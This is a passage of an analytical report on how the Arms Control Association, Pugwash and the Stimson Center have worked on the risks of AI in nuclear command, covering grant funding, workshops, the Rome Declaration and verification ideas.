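Fifteen months into the grant, neither the association nor the European Leadership Network had posted a menu, an exercise report or a research paper on its project page. The association's page is a single paragraph with a link to the network's longer description. The partners may have held private roundtables, but outsiders have no results to judge. The project has about nine months left, so it is too early to call it late.

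The closest thing to a public result was a briefing at the National Press Club in Washington on September 11, 2026, exactly a year after the date of the grant. Shanahan gave the main speech. The Arms Control Association's announcement, *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), lists two panelists, Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, and Matthew Sharp, a former State Department official now at MIT. Its title closely resembles the project's subtitle, "Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Operations". But the announcement doesn't credit Firebreaks or Carnegie, so the event may have been part of the association's regular program.

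In the speech, Shanahan updated his 2025 article to account for newer AI models. In November the Arms Control Association printed the speech in its journal, in the same issue as an article by Darryl Scarborough on how to make human control of nuclear command work in practice.

The association has also used the project's vocabulary in its policy proposals. In his September 2026 editorial, Kimball suggested that nuclear states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The project had not yet published any test of such a barrier.

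Other groups have been filling the gap that the partners identified. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published its own list of policy options on AI and nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute funded that report and its workshop (FAS 2026). In November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) introduced a University of Pennsylvania project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

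The Pennsylvania researchers give political acceptance more weight from the start, while Firebreaks begins with the dangers in nuclear operations. Another list of sensible ideas would now add less than it would have in 2025. The exercises are the more distinctive part of the association's plan, and a clear account of which measures failed in them would be especially useful.

### What $250,000 a year can buy

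The grant comes to $250,000 a year over 24 months. If the three organizations split it equally, each would get about $83,000 a year. The actual split is not public, and the lead organization may well keep more than an equal share.

At the Arms Control Association's average spending per employee, the grant would pay for the equivalent of 1.6 full-time people across all three organizations. The association has ten staff and an annual budget of about $1.6 million, according to the program for its *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). That is about $160,000 a person, including rent, travel and all other expenses.

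Another way is to subtract the other costs first. For a separate competition in June 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) allowed a 15 percent rate for indirect costs, such as office administration, and used $60,000 as an example of a year's research salary. If the same rate applies to Firebreaks, benefits add 30 percent to salaries, and roundtables, exercises and travel cost $40,000 a year, about $177,000 would remain for staff. The table compares junior researchers on $60,000 with senior analysts on an assumed $110,000.

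| Assumption | Cost of one full-time person per year | Full-time staff across the project | Equal share per organization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Association's average spending | $160,000 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Junior researchers | $78,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Senior analysts | $143,000 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, Carnegie is paying for between one and a little over two full-time jobs, split among three organizations. Fees for outside experts would reduce that number, while general support could cover extra hours at the association. The money should be enough to organize meetings, run a few modest exercises and write a serious report, but it would not pay for a standing technical team.

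### What Carnegie paid for elsewhere

In January 2026 the foundation announced another $8.2 million for 20 organizations. US Pugwash received $500,000, the same amount as Firebreaks, to support the research and diplomacy of leading scientists who are trying to reduce nuclear dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) does not mention AI in its description of the grant's purpose. Pugwash could use some of the money to discuss AI, but the award is not evidence of an AI program. Pugwash has much more freedom with this grant than the association has with Firebreaks, because "research and diplomatic efforts" could include almost any of Pugwash's nuclear work.

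Two of the 20 awards mention AI. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, received $450,000 to build a simulation that uses AI to model escalation and test ways of stopping it. The Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 for a program that will train 25 to 30 mid-career participants and aims to bring nuclear policy and AI closer together. Carnegie Corporation of New York justifies the program in its grant record, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, by saying that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical fluency to assess how AI will affect deterrence and arms control.

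The October and January lists contain 27 awards worth about $11.4 million. Only Firebreaks and the institute's training program have AI as their stated subject, and they account for $900,000, or about 8 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the one-sentence descriptions leave out much and several of the projects on emerging technologies will touch on AI. Even so, AI is not the main focus of Carnegie's interest in emerging technologies.

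The same is true of the Carnegie-led group of foundations. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported its launch in April 2025, when the funders named both space and AI as concerns. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that 12 of nearly 500 applications won a total of $5.44 million in the first round. Three of the winning projects deal with nuclear weapons or escalation in space. None of the winning projects' titles mentions AI. However, Perry World House won $385,000 for work on US-Chinese competition and emerging technologies, and its November paper appears to come from that award.

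### Who set the agenda

As a small organization, the Arms Control Association has good reason to follow the interests of Carnegie, which Kimball called the field's largest private philanthropy. In the association's April 2025 newsletter, *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, Kimball wrote that the association had relied almost entirely on private foundations and individual donors, and that many foundations had cut their support for nuclear work or left the field.

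The Firebreaks plan closely fits Carnegie's 2025 call. Carnegie wanted a mix of technical and policy expertise, and the association brought in an AI organization. Carnegie also encouraged international partners and practical recommendations, and the plan includes both. The project page repeats the call's language about "how and where technological developments affect nuclear risks". Any sensible applicant would tailor a proposal this way, but as a result, two years of staff time go to a problem and a format that the funder helped choose.

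A funder's priorities can also change faster than an organization's expertise. In its *Call for Proposals* (2016), Carnegie Corporation of New York asked for projects on new technologies and nuclear risk, including AI. Its request for a later competition, with a January 2023 deadline, was about the politics of US nuclear policy. The consortium's 2025 call listed emerging technologies first among five subjects. Its 2026 call lists three, starting with escalation and unstable crises, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to its science faculty. AI work could fit under that heading, but applicants would have to present it differently.

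Strong evidence supports the opposite reading, that Carnegie paid the association to go further with a subject it had already chosen. The journal had published on autonomous weapons since 2016 and on AI in nuclear command since 2020. In March 2021 Carnegie renewed its support for work on treaties, missile defense and nuclear testing, and the grant's description didn't mention emerging technologies. That same month, the association began its workshops on emerging technologies with German money. Emerging technologies first appear in the description of Carnegie's general support in June 2023, after both the workshop report and Klare's collected articles had come out.

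Carnegie has also let its grantees disagree with the premise of the call. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who lead the Princeton project, told the foundation that there was little evidence that recent technology had significantly changed any country's nuclear strategy. James McKeon, the program officer, welcomed the disagreement.

The call probably influenced the form of the association's AI work more than its choice of subject. With about ten staff, the association could have kept publishing outside experts on AI without this grant, but a series of exercises with two partners would have been much harder to afford. AI has also not become the main focus of its program. The June 2026 annual meeting had panels on the Nonproliferation Treaty, the Middle East and multilateral diplomacy, but none on AI.

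In August Kimball asked supporters for special donations to strengthen the association's ability to work on AI in nuclear operations. His appeal, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), does not mention Firebreaks, but it suggests that he wants the work to continue with money from more sources. The association will need those sources to continue the work after the Carnegie money runs out in 2027.

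## Meetings and declarations at Pugwash

The Arms Control Association's work on AI has mostly consisted of publications, though it now plans to run exercises. Pugwash has worked on the subject almost entirely by holding meetings. The AI archive on its website has only four items, all from 2025 or 2026: a webinar, a one-day workshop, an assembly of Nobel laureates and the appointment of a research fellow. The archive omits AI sessions at larger conferences.

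### How a meeting runs

The 63rd Pugwash Conference met in Hiroshima from November 1 to 5, 2025. The program lists most plenary sessions as open or closed (Pugwash, 2025). Atomic bomb survivors, local leaders and disarmament campaigners spoke in the open sessions, while the closed sessions dealt mainly with current conflicts. The organizers scheduled Iran's deputy foreign minister, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser and a panel on European security for the same morning. The panel included a former Ukrainian foreign minister, a Russian analyst and Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board.

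Most of the speakers were academics or former officials, which is typical of Track II dialogue. A few serving officials also took part, so some sessions were closer to Track 1.5. Working groups met between the plenaries, for about seven and a half hours in total, and reported on the last day. The conference ended with a declaration. Foundations, Japanese companies, local governments and religious groups helped pay for the conference.

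The argument for such meetings is that experts can try out ideas that officials could not raise without seeming to commit their governments, then take the ones that hold up to people in power at home. One of the Hiroshima speakers, the American physicist Frank von Hippel, had worked from 1983 to 1990 with Evgenyi Velikhov, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. According to von Hippel's biography in the program, their initiatives helped to end the US-Soviet arms race and cut the world's nuclear warheads by about 85 percent. That is generous, since much of this resulted from political change in Moscow. But Velikhov had direct access to a leader who wanted new ideas, which is when informal contact is most likely to matter.

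Access is harder to arrange on secret subjects. In separate Track II talks in 2024, American scholars and former officials met Chinese scholars and former military officers in a Shanghai hotel. According to Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in five years*, the US State Department said that such talks could be beneficial but could not replace formal negotiations, because the Chinese government often compartmentalizes the relevant knowledge. This seriously limits talks about AI, since a Chinese or American physicist at a Pugwash meeting may have no idea what software runs in their own country's warning center.

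### AI work before 2025

Pugwash was interested in new weapons technology long before it held a meeting on AI. In the mid-2010s its then president, Jayantha Dhanapala, joined the delegation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at UN talks on autonomous weapons. Cyber security was then the main subject on Pugwash's archive page *Disruptive Technologies and Strategic Stability*, with workshops in Geneva, in Bariloche, Argentina, and online between 2018 and 2022. A December 2019 workshop dealt with hypersonic weapons. AI first appears in a title on that page in January 2025, almost five years after Klare's article on automated nuclear command.

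National and student groups moved sooner. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *CPG 2022 Policy Conference program* (2023) lists a panel that had only one hour to cover AI, space security, cyberwar and the future of warfare. In January 2024, Student/Young Pugwash in the United Kingdom held a whole conference on AI at King's College London. Peace News reported that many of the papers were about AI and nuclear weapons. Jingjie He argued that AI could improve the remote sensing that arms control relies on, but that opponents could undermine it by corrupting a model's training data. Veerle Moyson looked to the nuclear treaties for lessons on autonomous weapons, and Océane Van Geluwe warned against overstating what such systems can do. AI in verification and the lessons of nuclear treaties were both on the agenda when Pugwash's senior experts met in Rome two and a half years later.

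The British students also campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to British Pugwash's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they coordinated an updated study of how UK universities help develop these weapons, with publication planned for autumn 2026. The study has little to do with nuclear command, but it is one of the few pieces of AI research any part of Pugwash has done.

### A webinar, an assembly and a conference session

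On January 26, 2025, Pugwash and two other winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, held a webinar on AI in nuclear weapons systems. The best-known speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern neural networks. The other speakers named on Pugwash's *Autonomous Armageddon* page were Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, leaders of the two partner groups, and a representative of Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors. Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist and Pugwash's secretary general, moderated. The webinar was more public advocacy than dialogue, since the panel included well-known critics of nuclear weapons and unsafe AI but nobody who had run a nuclear command system or spoke for a nuclear-armed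 government.

About 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago from July 14 to 16, 2025, for the Nobel Laureate Assembly. Two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, had proposed it after laureates issued a declaration at Mainau, Germany, in 2024. Pugwash hosted the assembly with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a University of Chicago laboratory on existential risk and the Outrider Foundation. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists AI in nuclear command as one of eight subjects for the off-the-record panels.

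One of the nine recommendations in the Chicago declaration deals with AI. The signers asked every nuclear-armed state to ensure "meaningful and enhanced" human control, to give leaders more time to check a warning, and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two-person rule would be a major change in the United States, where the president alone can order a launch. It would only partly protect against AI errors, though, because a mistake in a briefing from one program could mislead both people.

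During the week of the assembly, Hallberg told *Nature* that scientists' back channels were no longer working as they had in the Cold War, and that competition was replacing cooperation in science and diplomacy.

AI came up again at the Hiroshima conference that November, in a plenary on disruptive technologies. The session was open, unlike the talks on Iran and Ukraine. Its panelists came from universities in Japan, the United States and Canada, so it could inform an audience but was not a dialogue between nuclear rivals. The panelists included Herb Lin, who later spoke at the Arms Control Association's September 2026 briefing, and Paul Meyer, a retired Canadian ambassador.

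Meyer (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, compared the state of diplomacy on space, cyber operations and AI. Cyber diplomacy was furthest along. Governments had agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, and a permanent UN forum was due to start in 2026. Most of the UN's work on military AI had dealt with conventional autonomous weapons and required consensus, which let a few states block progress. Some governments therefore wanted to move the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Meyer suggested that the five nuclear states recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty issue a joint statement on human control, like the one by Biden and Xi. He also asked whether commanders who depend on AI decision support would still have meaningful agency, which such a statement would not resolve.

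A working group at the same conference spent one of its four sessions on AI and nuclear weapons, or a little less than two hours if the sessions were equally long. *Working Group 6 Report* (Ibbotson and Bordin, 2025) records that the group wanted to understand how different kinds of AI enter nuclear operations before recommending any rules. The group also found no single definition of human control, because the meaning changes with the level at which a military uses the software, from a person checking one satellite image to a president considering a launch. It recommended more contact between senior policymakers and the managers of technical programs, who may know what a system does but have no say in how leaders use it.

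### The Rome workshop

Eight months later the discussion was more specific. On July 13, 2026, Pugwash gathered 20 specialists in Rome for a one-day consultation. They came from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. The agenda had four items:

- the general challenges of AI
- AI in early warning, intelligence assessment and nuclear command
- AI in verifying arms control and disarmament
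- lessons from the control of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction for governing AI

Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) summarizes the discussion without naming the 20 participants or their employers. It presents a range of views rather than a consensus statement or a policy position, so a particular finding may have had the support of all the participants or only a few.

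#### Control in name only

The participants discussed how a human in the loop can have only nominal control when software selects the information and frames the options. They held that meaningful control requires understanding, independent assessments, and the time and authority to refuse.

The summary adds that AI may process information faster, but people then need time to check the result. Suppose a program cuts the sorting of radar and satellite data from six minutes to one, and officers need four minutes to compare its answer with the original signals. They gain only one minute. If they skip the check, they gain five, but they must trust the program completely. A government that counts only the faster processing will overestimate how much time its leaders have.

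Human and machine weaknesses can also make each other worse. A leader who already expects an attack may accept a doubtful alert without question, especially if analysts with the same expectation chose the data behind it. This is plausible, and it would explain why adding a person may not correct the machine's errors. But the workshop was a discussion among experts, and the summary cites no experiment showing how often this happens. The West Point experiment on automation bias suggests that the frequency depends partly on training.

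#### Companies that know little about nuclear weapons

According to the summary, frontier AI companies influence the technology and also shape how governments understand threats and which forms of restraint seem realistic. Commercial competition and the idea of an international race encourage rapid deployment, and governments increasingly depend on private systems. Yet the companies often lack nuclear expertise, and officials do not know enough about how the companies build and deploy their products.

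People from industry attended, which is unusual for Pugwash's nuclear work, and the other participants especially welcomed them. Such a meeting could correct simple misunderstandings on both sides. For example, an engineer might learn that a model update could invalidate months of training for officers in a warning center. Without the attendees' names, it is impossible to judge whether anyone took that lesson back to a company with military customers.

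#### Better verification and its side effects

AI could help inspectors examine satellite images, detect possible nuclear tests and combine evidence from several sources. It might also strengthen the chain of custody, the record showing that nobody has replaced or tampered with an item such as a warhead awaiting dismantlement. Where inspectors cannot visit a site, image analysis could partly make up for the lack of access.

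Inspectors would need to know where the data came from, how the program analyzed it and how uncertain the result was. They would also have to consider whether a state had hidden something or fooled the software. An accusation based on an analysis nobody can explain would be easy to reject. Even an excellent tool cannot settle a dispute if the accused government refuses to cooperate.

The participants also considered the problems that arise if AI makes surveillance too good. Under a treaty, governments agree on what the other side may inspect, but AI-enabled surveillance could let one side learn much more without the other's consent, including where its mobile missiles are. Images that help confirm a limit on launchers could also help an enemy destroy them, so the observed country has a motive to hide its forces. For this reason, the summary treats predictability and restraint as the deeper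 purpose of arms control and information as only a means to them.

This qualifies the optimism of some earlier Pugwash discussions. The Hiroshima working group had presented AI as an asset for peace that could help predict behavior, map attitudes and assist negotiations. The workshop gives reason to ask who would control such tools and whether both sides would have them.

#### Where the comparison with nuclear treaties fails

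Nuclear arms control has usually dealt with physical objects that belong to governments. AI is a general-purpose technology, and private companies develop much of it. The same image-recognition model might sort medical scans or detect missile trucks. The participants therefore doubted that any one treaty or institution would be enough.

They proposed several layers of rules. A binding ban could apply to the most dangerous uses, while export controls, voluntary standards and industry codes could cover others. The rules would deal with weaponization and specific military applications and leave most AI development alone. Uses of concern included those that shorten nuclear decision-making, weaken command systems or help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces.

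The participants wanted governments to agree early on basic norms, without waiting until they could verify everything. The most important norm was that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise that nobody can check is weaker than a treaty with inspections, but governments have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. Agreeing on rules for the software that informs the decision is harder, because faster analysis may seem to offer an advantage.

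The summary gives examples of measures for that part of the problem. It does not explain them in detail, but they could work as follows:

| Measure | How it could help |
|---|---|
| Stronger authentication of orders and information | Officers could confirm that a message or sensor report came from the right source |
| Technical interlocks | A system could not take a dangerous step until a separate condition was met |
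| Visible and manageable failures | Operators would notice a fault and have a practiced way to continue without the software |
| Restrictions on silent software updates | A supplier could not change a program without telling the people who rely on it |
| Agreements not to attack nuclear command systems | A leader would have less reason to interpret a failed sensor as the start of an attack |
| Openness about what AI is used for | Rivals would have less need to assume the worst |

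Stronger authentication would not detect a mistaken reading from a genuine sensor. The restriction on updates is easier to defend because a government could adopt it through its own contracts, without inspections or a rival's agreement. Several of these measures resemble the safeguards that the Firebreaks partners plan to test, but the workshop did not test any of them.

The participants advised researchers to stop producing broad studies of AI and nuclear command and to develop practical proposals for verification, transparency, confidence-building and new institutions. They mentioned an AI security summit, an international body to coordinate or set standards, and a global industry association for AI safety. These three ideas are still very general. The next meeting could ask military engineers and suppliers to draft a rule for one measure, such as the limit on software updates.

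### The assembly and the Rome Declaration

The day after the workshop, the much larger Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War began at the Borgo Laudato Si', part of the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. It ran from July 14 to 16, 2026. Clarke reported that it had more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts from more than 30 institutions and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

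The Vatican hosted the assembly, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes as an outgrowth of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 on protecting human dignity in the age of AI. Pugwash calls itself "an organizing partner" on its web page *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. Hallberg gave a keynote on the first day, and a photograph on the page shows eight Pugwash participants. One of them, the Japanese nuclear policy expert Tatsujiro Suzuki, appeared on a panel with the China specialist Tong Zhao, according to APLN (2026), a network of policy experts in the Asia-Pacific region. These sources do not show who wrote the declaration or how much of it came from Pugwash.

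The signing took place at Rome's city hall on the last day. Accounts differ on how many people signed. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, counted over a dozen Nobel laureates, while Angelus News put the total at more than 200 academics, innovators and laureates. The larger figure may include people who attended but did not sign, although according to its text, the participants adopted the declaration.

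The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) sets out six principles. Under the first, governments and companies should prevent an AI arms race by sharing benefits and holding back the most destabilizing uses. Under the second, companies should publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability if the models do not follow them. It also says that no government should permit fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, unless people can monitor the process and stop it.

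The third principle, on responsible use, contains the main nuclear clauses. The signers say that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They want an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control. They also want nuclear states to review their forces for weaknesses that would allow unauthorized control or manipulation by AI.

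The treaty proposal depends on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define and no government would apply to its own program. The declaration also leaves "meaningful human control" undefined, although the workshop had produced a usable list of conditions three days earlier. A treaty could start with those conditions, for example by requiring a source of warning that does not pass through the same software.

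Under responsible governance, the signers ask for shared verification and evaluations that would make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible. In the fifth principle, they call for education and a larger role for young people. In the last, they ask for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period. Until then, they want states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and move away from launch-on-warning, the policy of firing back before incoming missiles land.

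Those last proposals are older than the AI debate, but they may do more for human control than the AI clauses. A president who does not have to respond before impact has time to question a warning, whatever software produced it. The proposals are politically difficult because a country that fears losing its land-based missiles in a first strike may want to keep the option to launch them quickly.

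Participants in the workshop wanted rules on military uses of AI and advised against trying to regulate all AI development, while the assembly's declaration called for the means to slow frontier development in general. Both approaches could be useful, since rules for nuclear command would not restrain a powerful model used elsewhere. But they require different experts and negotiations, and Pugwash will have to choose where to put its limited time.

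The Rome text has far more on AI companies than the Chicago text but less detail on the launch decision, and it omits the two-person rule. Its broader scope reflects who was invited and probably made the declaration easier for AI researchers and religious leaders to support.

### What has followed

Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point but thought its practical value would depend on governments turning the principles into rules and developers making relevant systems transparent. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly invites the public to sign the declaration on its page *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*. More signatures would show support, but the declaration would still need the missing definitions.

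On July 29 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published an appeal asking the US to support tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The appeal came less than two weeks after the Rome Declaration and overlaps with its passage on slowing frontier AI. The timing alone is weak evidence that the declaration influenced the appeal, because AI researchers had their own reasons to worry about the subject.

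On September 17, 2026, a Pugwash delegation took part in the Linhu Think Tank's lecture series on arms control and global security, according to Pugwash's *Nuclear Weapons* page. The series title does not mention AI, so the event is weak evidence that Pugwash followed up on the Rome meetings.

Pugwash has good contacts in Beijing for Track II dialogue on AI. In September 2025 Hallberg met Peng Qinghua, the president of the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament and a vice chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature. Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* describes the visit. Hallberg has also spoken at a nonproliferation conference in Moscow. Through these contacts, Pugwash could take a precise proposal to people near power more discreetly than it could with a public declaration.

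Public evidence so far shows that the meetings took place, who attended some of them and what the participants published. Schmidt said after the Rome assembly that bringing the groups together had clarified the risk, which suggests at least one participant found it valuable. Connecting a meeting to a government's decision is much harder. The agreement between Biden and Xi cannot have resulted from this series, because they made it in November 2024, two months before the first webinar. On another subject, the Chicago signers asked Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START immediately, but the treaty expired the following February without one.

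Better evidence would resemble the record of the 1967 Vietnam contacts, which includes a former defense secretary's account of the intermediaries' role. For AI, an official might say that a rule on software updates in warning systems came from a discussion in Rome, or a government document might use unusual wording from the workshop soon after a participant briefed its author. Such evidence may take years to appear, and private advice may never leave any. The lack of a visible result so far is therefore only weak evidence that the workshop was not useful, but it leaves Pugwash with no basis for claiming an effect on policy.

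### Who does the work

Pugwash covers AI in a project called Emerging Technologies and Strategic Stability. It lists Götz Neuneck, a German physicist who chairs its council, as the project lead, and one staff member, Nicolas Ayala Arboleda. The project also covers other emerging technologies, and Pugwash plans seminars, workshops and policy briefs on them.

Ayala Arboleda became the first Pugwash-Carnegie Fellow for Science and Security in June 2026, less than three weeks before the Rome workshop. He has studied international relations at Warwick and politics and technology at the Technical University of Munich, according to the European Leadership Network's *Nicolas Ayala Arboleda* page. He has worked mainly on space and quantum technology, and has published on encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This work is relevant to satellites and secure communications, both parts of NC3,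 but it is not experience in building or testing AI models.

He is also the only staff member listed on a second project, about the effects of nuclear war. In its announcement, Pugwash identifies this second project as the Pugwash-Carnegie project and describes the technology work more loosely, as a broader area he will support. The stated purpose of Carnegie's grant to US Pugwash does not mention AI. The announcement also describes him as a senior consultant at the space consultancy Novaspace, so he may not work for Pugwash full time.

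Neuneck has followed new military technology for many years and led a working group on it at an earlier conference in Istanbul. Pugwash can also call on scientists in its wider network. David Harel, an Israeli computer scientist, spoke at Hiroshima, although his panel was about scientists and nuclear threats in general. Knowing whom to invite may be enough for a one-day meeting, but turning the workshop's list into tested proposals would take sustained work between meetings. For now, one fellow with two projects would do most of that work, though Hallberg expects to appoint more.

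## AI across the Stimson Center's research programs

Pugwash handles AI in a single project, while several Stimson Center programs have taken it up separately, usually through topics they already studied. Stimson's work closest to nuclear command was an early workshop on military AI, held in 2019.

### Two days at UN headquarters

In August 2019 the UN disarmament office, Stimson and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organization, held a two-day meeting at UN headquarters in New York for experts from governments, industry and research institutions. The Swiss government paid for the meeting, which took place eight months before Klare's article on automated nuclear command appeared. UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records the meeting and contains a summary by Melanie Sisson, a defense specialist at Stimson,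 and papers that the organizers commissioned from American, Russian and Chinese authors.

The participants distinguished software that helps a person decide from machines that act on their own. Autonomous weapons had received most of the public attention, but the group saw several other risks. One was that as AI systems become more complex, fewer people can follow how they work, so users start to rely on trust and become less likely to notice faults. Fear of a faster opponent could make this worse.

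Participants debated whether an attacker could use AI effectively to corrupt command systems, including those that give early warning of a nuclear attack. They also noted that malfunctions would be harder to identify once a military had connected several AI systems. Shanahan gave a similar warning six years later.

Participants also disagreed about whether existing international law could govern every military use of AI. Some doubted that it could, and feared that applying old rules, such as the laws of war, might have unintended effects. The group generally agreed that governments would need several approaches at once, including self-regulation, more openness and agreements among states.

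One of the more practical ideas was to include companies on the committees that review new weapons. A company engineer could tell the committee which conditions the designers had never tested. But the company also wants to sell the weapon, so the committee would need someone independent to check the engineer's answer.

Paul Scharre, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia and Wu Jinhuai of China wrote the commissioned papers. Klare later borrowed Scharre's idea of a flash war. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, compared the papers in an introduction. Wu expected automation to make the outcome of a war more predictable, so that countries would fight only when they had a strong chance of winning. Spindel thought this could mean fewer wars. But that would happen only if both sides believed the same prediction. Two governments with different data could each predict victory,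 and a forecast of an easy win could encourage the stronger side to attack.

All three authors pointed out that no referee can call a time-out in a war. This is a problem for the automatic halts that Scharre recommends, because a military circuit breaker restrains only the side that installs it, unlike one on a stock exchange, which can stop every trader at once. A government might therefore refuse to install one unless its rival did the same. Spindel also recalled that American leaders changed their minds about attacking during the Cuban missile crisis. If they had given a program advance authority to act, they could not have relied on it to reconsider.

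This meeting is easier to assess than Pugwash's Rome workshop because readers can see what an American, a Russian and a Chinese author each argued. However, Sisson's summary does not attribute participants' views by name. The organizers called the meeting an initial dialogue and hoped more would follow, but Stimson's later work on AI went mostly in other directions.

### Nuclear materials and forged evidence

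Much of Stimson's technical nuclear work concerns nuclear materials, not the decision to launch weapons. Nuclear security protects these materials from theft and sabotage, while safeguards use inspections and records to check whether a country is diverting civilian material to weapons.

In their work on security, Stimson researchers focused on social bias, which is different from automation bias. They warned that AI could reproduce prejudices at every stage of employment. For example, a nuclear plant might use a program to identify employees who could become a threat, and train it on ten years of investigations in which supervisors looked much more often at foreign-born staff. The records would show more violations by those employees because supervisors looked harder for them, so the program would keep sending investigators to the same people. This would be unfair to them, and a real thief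 from another group would be more likely to go unnoticed. Stimson's nuclear security program also held an online event in January 2024 about bias in nuclear security, a problem that exists with or without AI.

Cindy Vestergaard, a political scientist, directed the Stimson Center's safeguards program from 2016 to 2022 and its blockchain program from 2018 to 2022, according to the center's *Cindy Vestergaard* page. A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a shared record that no single participant can quietly alter. The center looked for ways to use blockchains in nuclear security, safeguards, export controls and the chemical trade. After a period at DataTrails, a data-provenance company, Vestergaard returned to head a new program, Converging Technologies and Global Security, which the center announced around March 2024.

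The new program covers AI along with ledgers, 3D printing, genetic engineering and nuclear technology. The Stimson Center's *Converging Technology and Global Security* page describes tests of ledgers for safeguards, nuclear security and trade in sensitive materials as an example of the program's current projects. This work is close to what the blockchain program was already doing.

The program's main publication on AI is *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard 2025), a policy memo on how AI, quantum technologies, synthetic biology and 3D printing could help or hinder efforts to stop the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Canada's foreign ministry, where Vestergaard once worked, commissioned the memo for a meeting of experts at Wilton Park, a British conference center. Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and the G7-led Global Partnership against weapons of mass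 destruction was preparing a strategy on these technologies. The Stimson Center's listing also credits colleagues, including Christina McAllister, who works on nuclear security, and Julian Mueller-Kaler, who leads a fellowship on AI.

Vestergaard argues that inspectors should move from "trust but verify" to "verify then trust". In the older approach, an inspector might check a country's declaration against evidence such as camera footage. But AI makes evidence easier to fake, including video and the test certificates for reactor parts. An inspector would therefore have to establish where a file came from and whether anyone had changed it before using it to judge a country's compliance.

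A camera at a uranium plant could compute a short digital fingerprint of each hour of video and immediately record it on a ledger. If someone later replaced the footage, the new file's fingerprint would not match the recorded one. But the ledger could not show that the camera had been pointing at the right door, and it would preserve a false entry as reliably as a true one. Inspectors would still need seals, visits and other independent evidence.

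Vestergaard also notes that people often propose a human in the loop, but regulators seldom discuss where in a chain of decisions a person is most needed. This problem applies directly to nuclear command. In safeguards, a program might discard ninety hours of video in which it detected no movement and send the other ten to an inspector. The inspector is in the loop but cannot find a mistake in the discarded video. Checking a random sample of it might be a better use of some of the inspector's time.

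The memo has only one passage on AI in nuclear weapons systems. In it, Vestergaard warns that opaque software could make miscalculation and escalation more likely, but she does not explain how. Her forecast about AI agents has also held up poorly. In mid-2025 she knew that agents for particular tasks were already in use, but she thought systems able to set and pursue goals might be a decade away. By late 2026, AI agents were completing long projects with little supervision.

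She published a second memo, *Harnessing AI to Move from Threat to Threat Reduction*, in January 2026. Its title emphasizes the benefits of AI for people who work against these weapons. She had also discussed such benefits in the first memo, where she suggested that AI could help analyze countries' declarations and trace the source of a biological threat.

### AI at the United Nations

Stimson's cyber program follows AI mainly through the UN. *AI on the Agenda*, by Allison Pytlak and Kathleen Scoggin, describes the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI. Pytlak, who writes mostly about cyber diplomacy, wrote a similar account with Shreya Lad around the spring of 2024, about a Council meeting on cyber threats.

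The program mainly argues for holding cyber attackers accountable. *Beyond Denial*, by James Siebens, Pytlak and Scoggin, connects cyber deterrence to legal procedures and sanctions, so that attackers face penalties as well as better defenses. Punishing attackers requires identifying them, and the program has held public events on that problem since 2021. AI could make identification harder if, for example, an attacker used a model to imitate another group's code, but the case for accountability would be much the same without AI.

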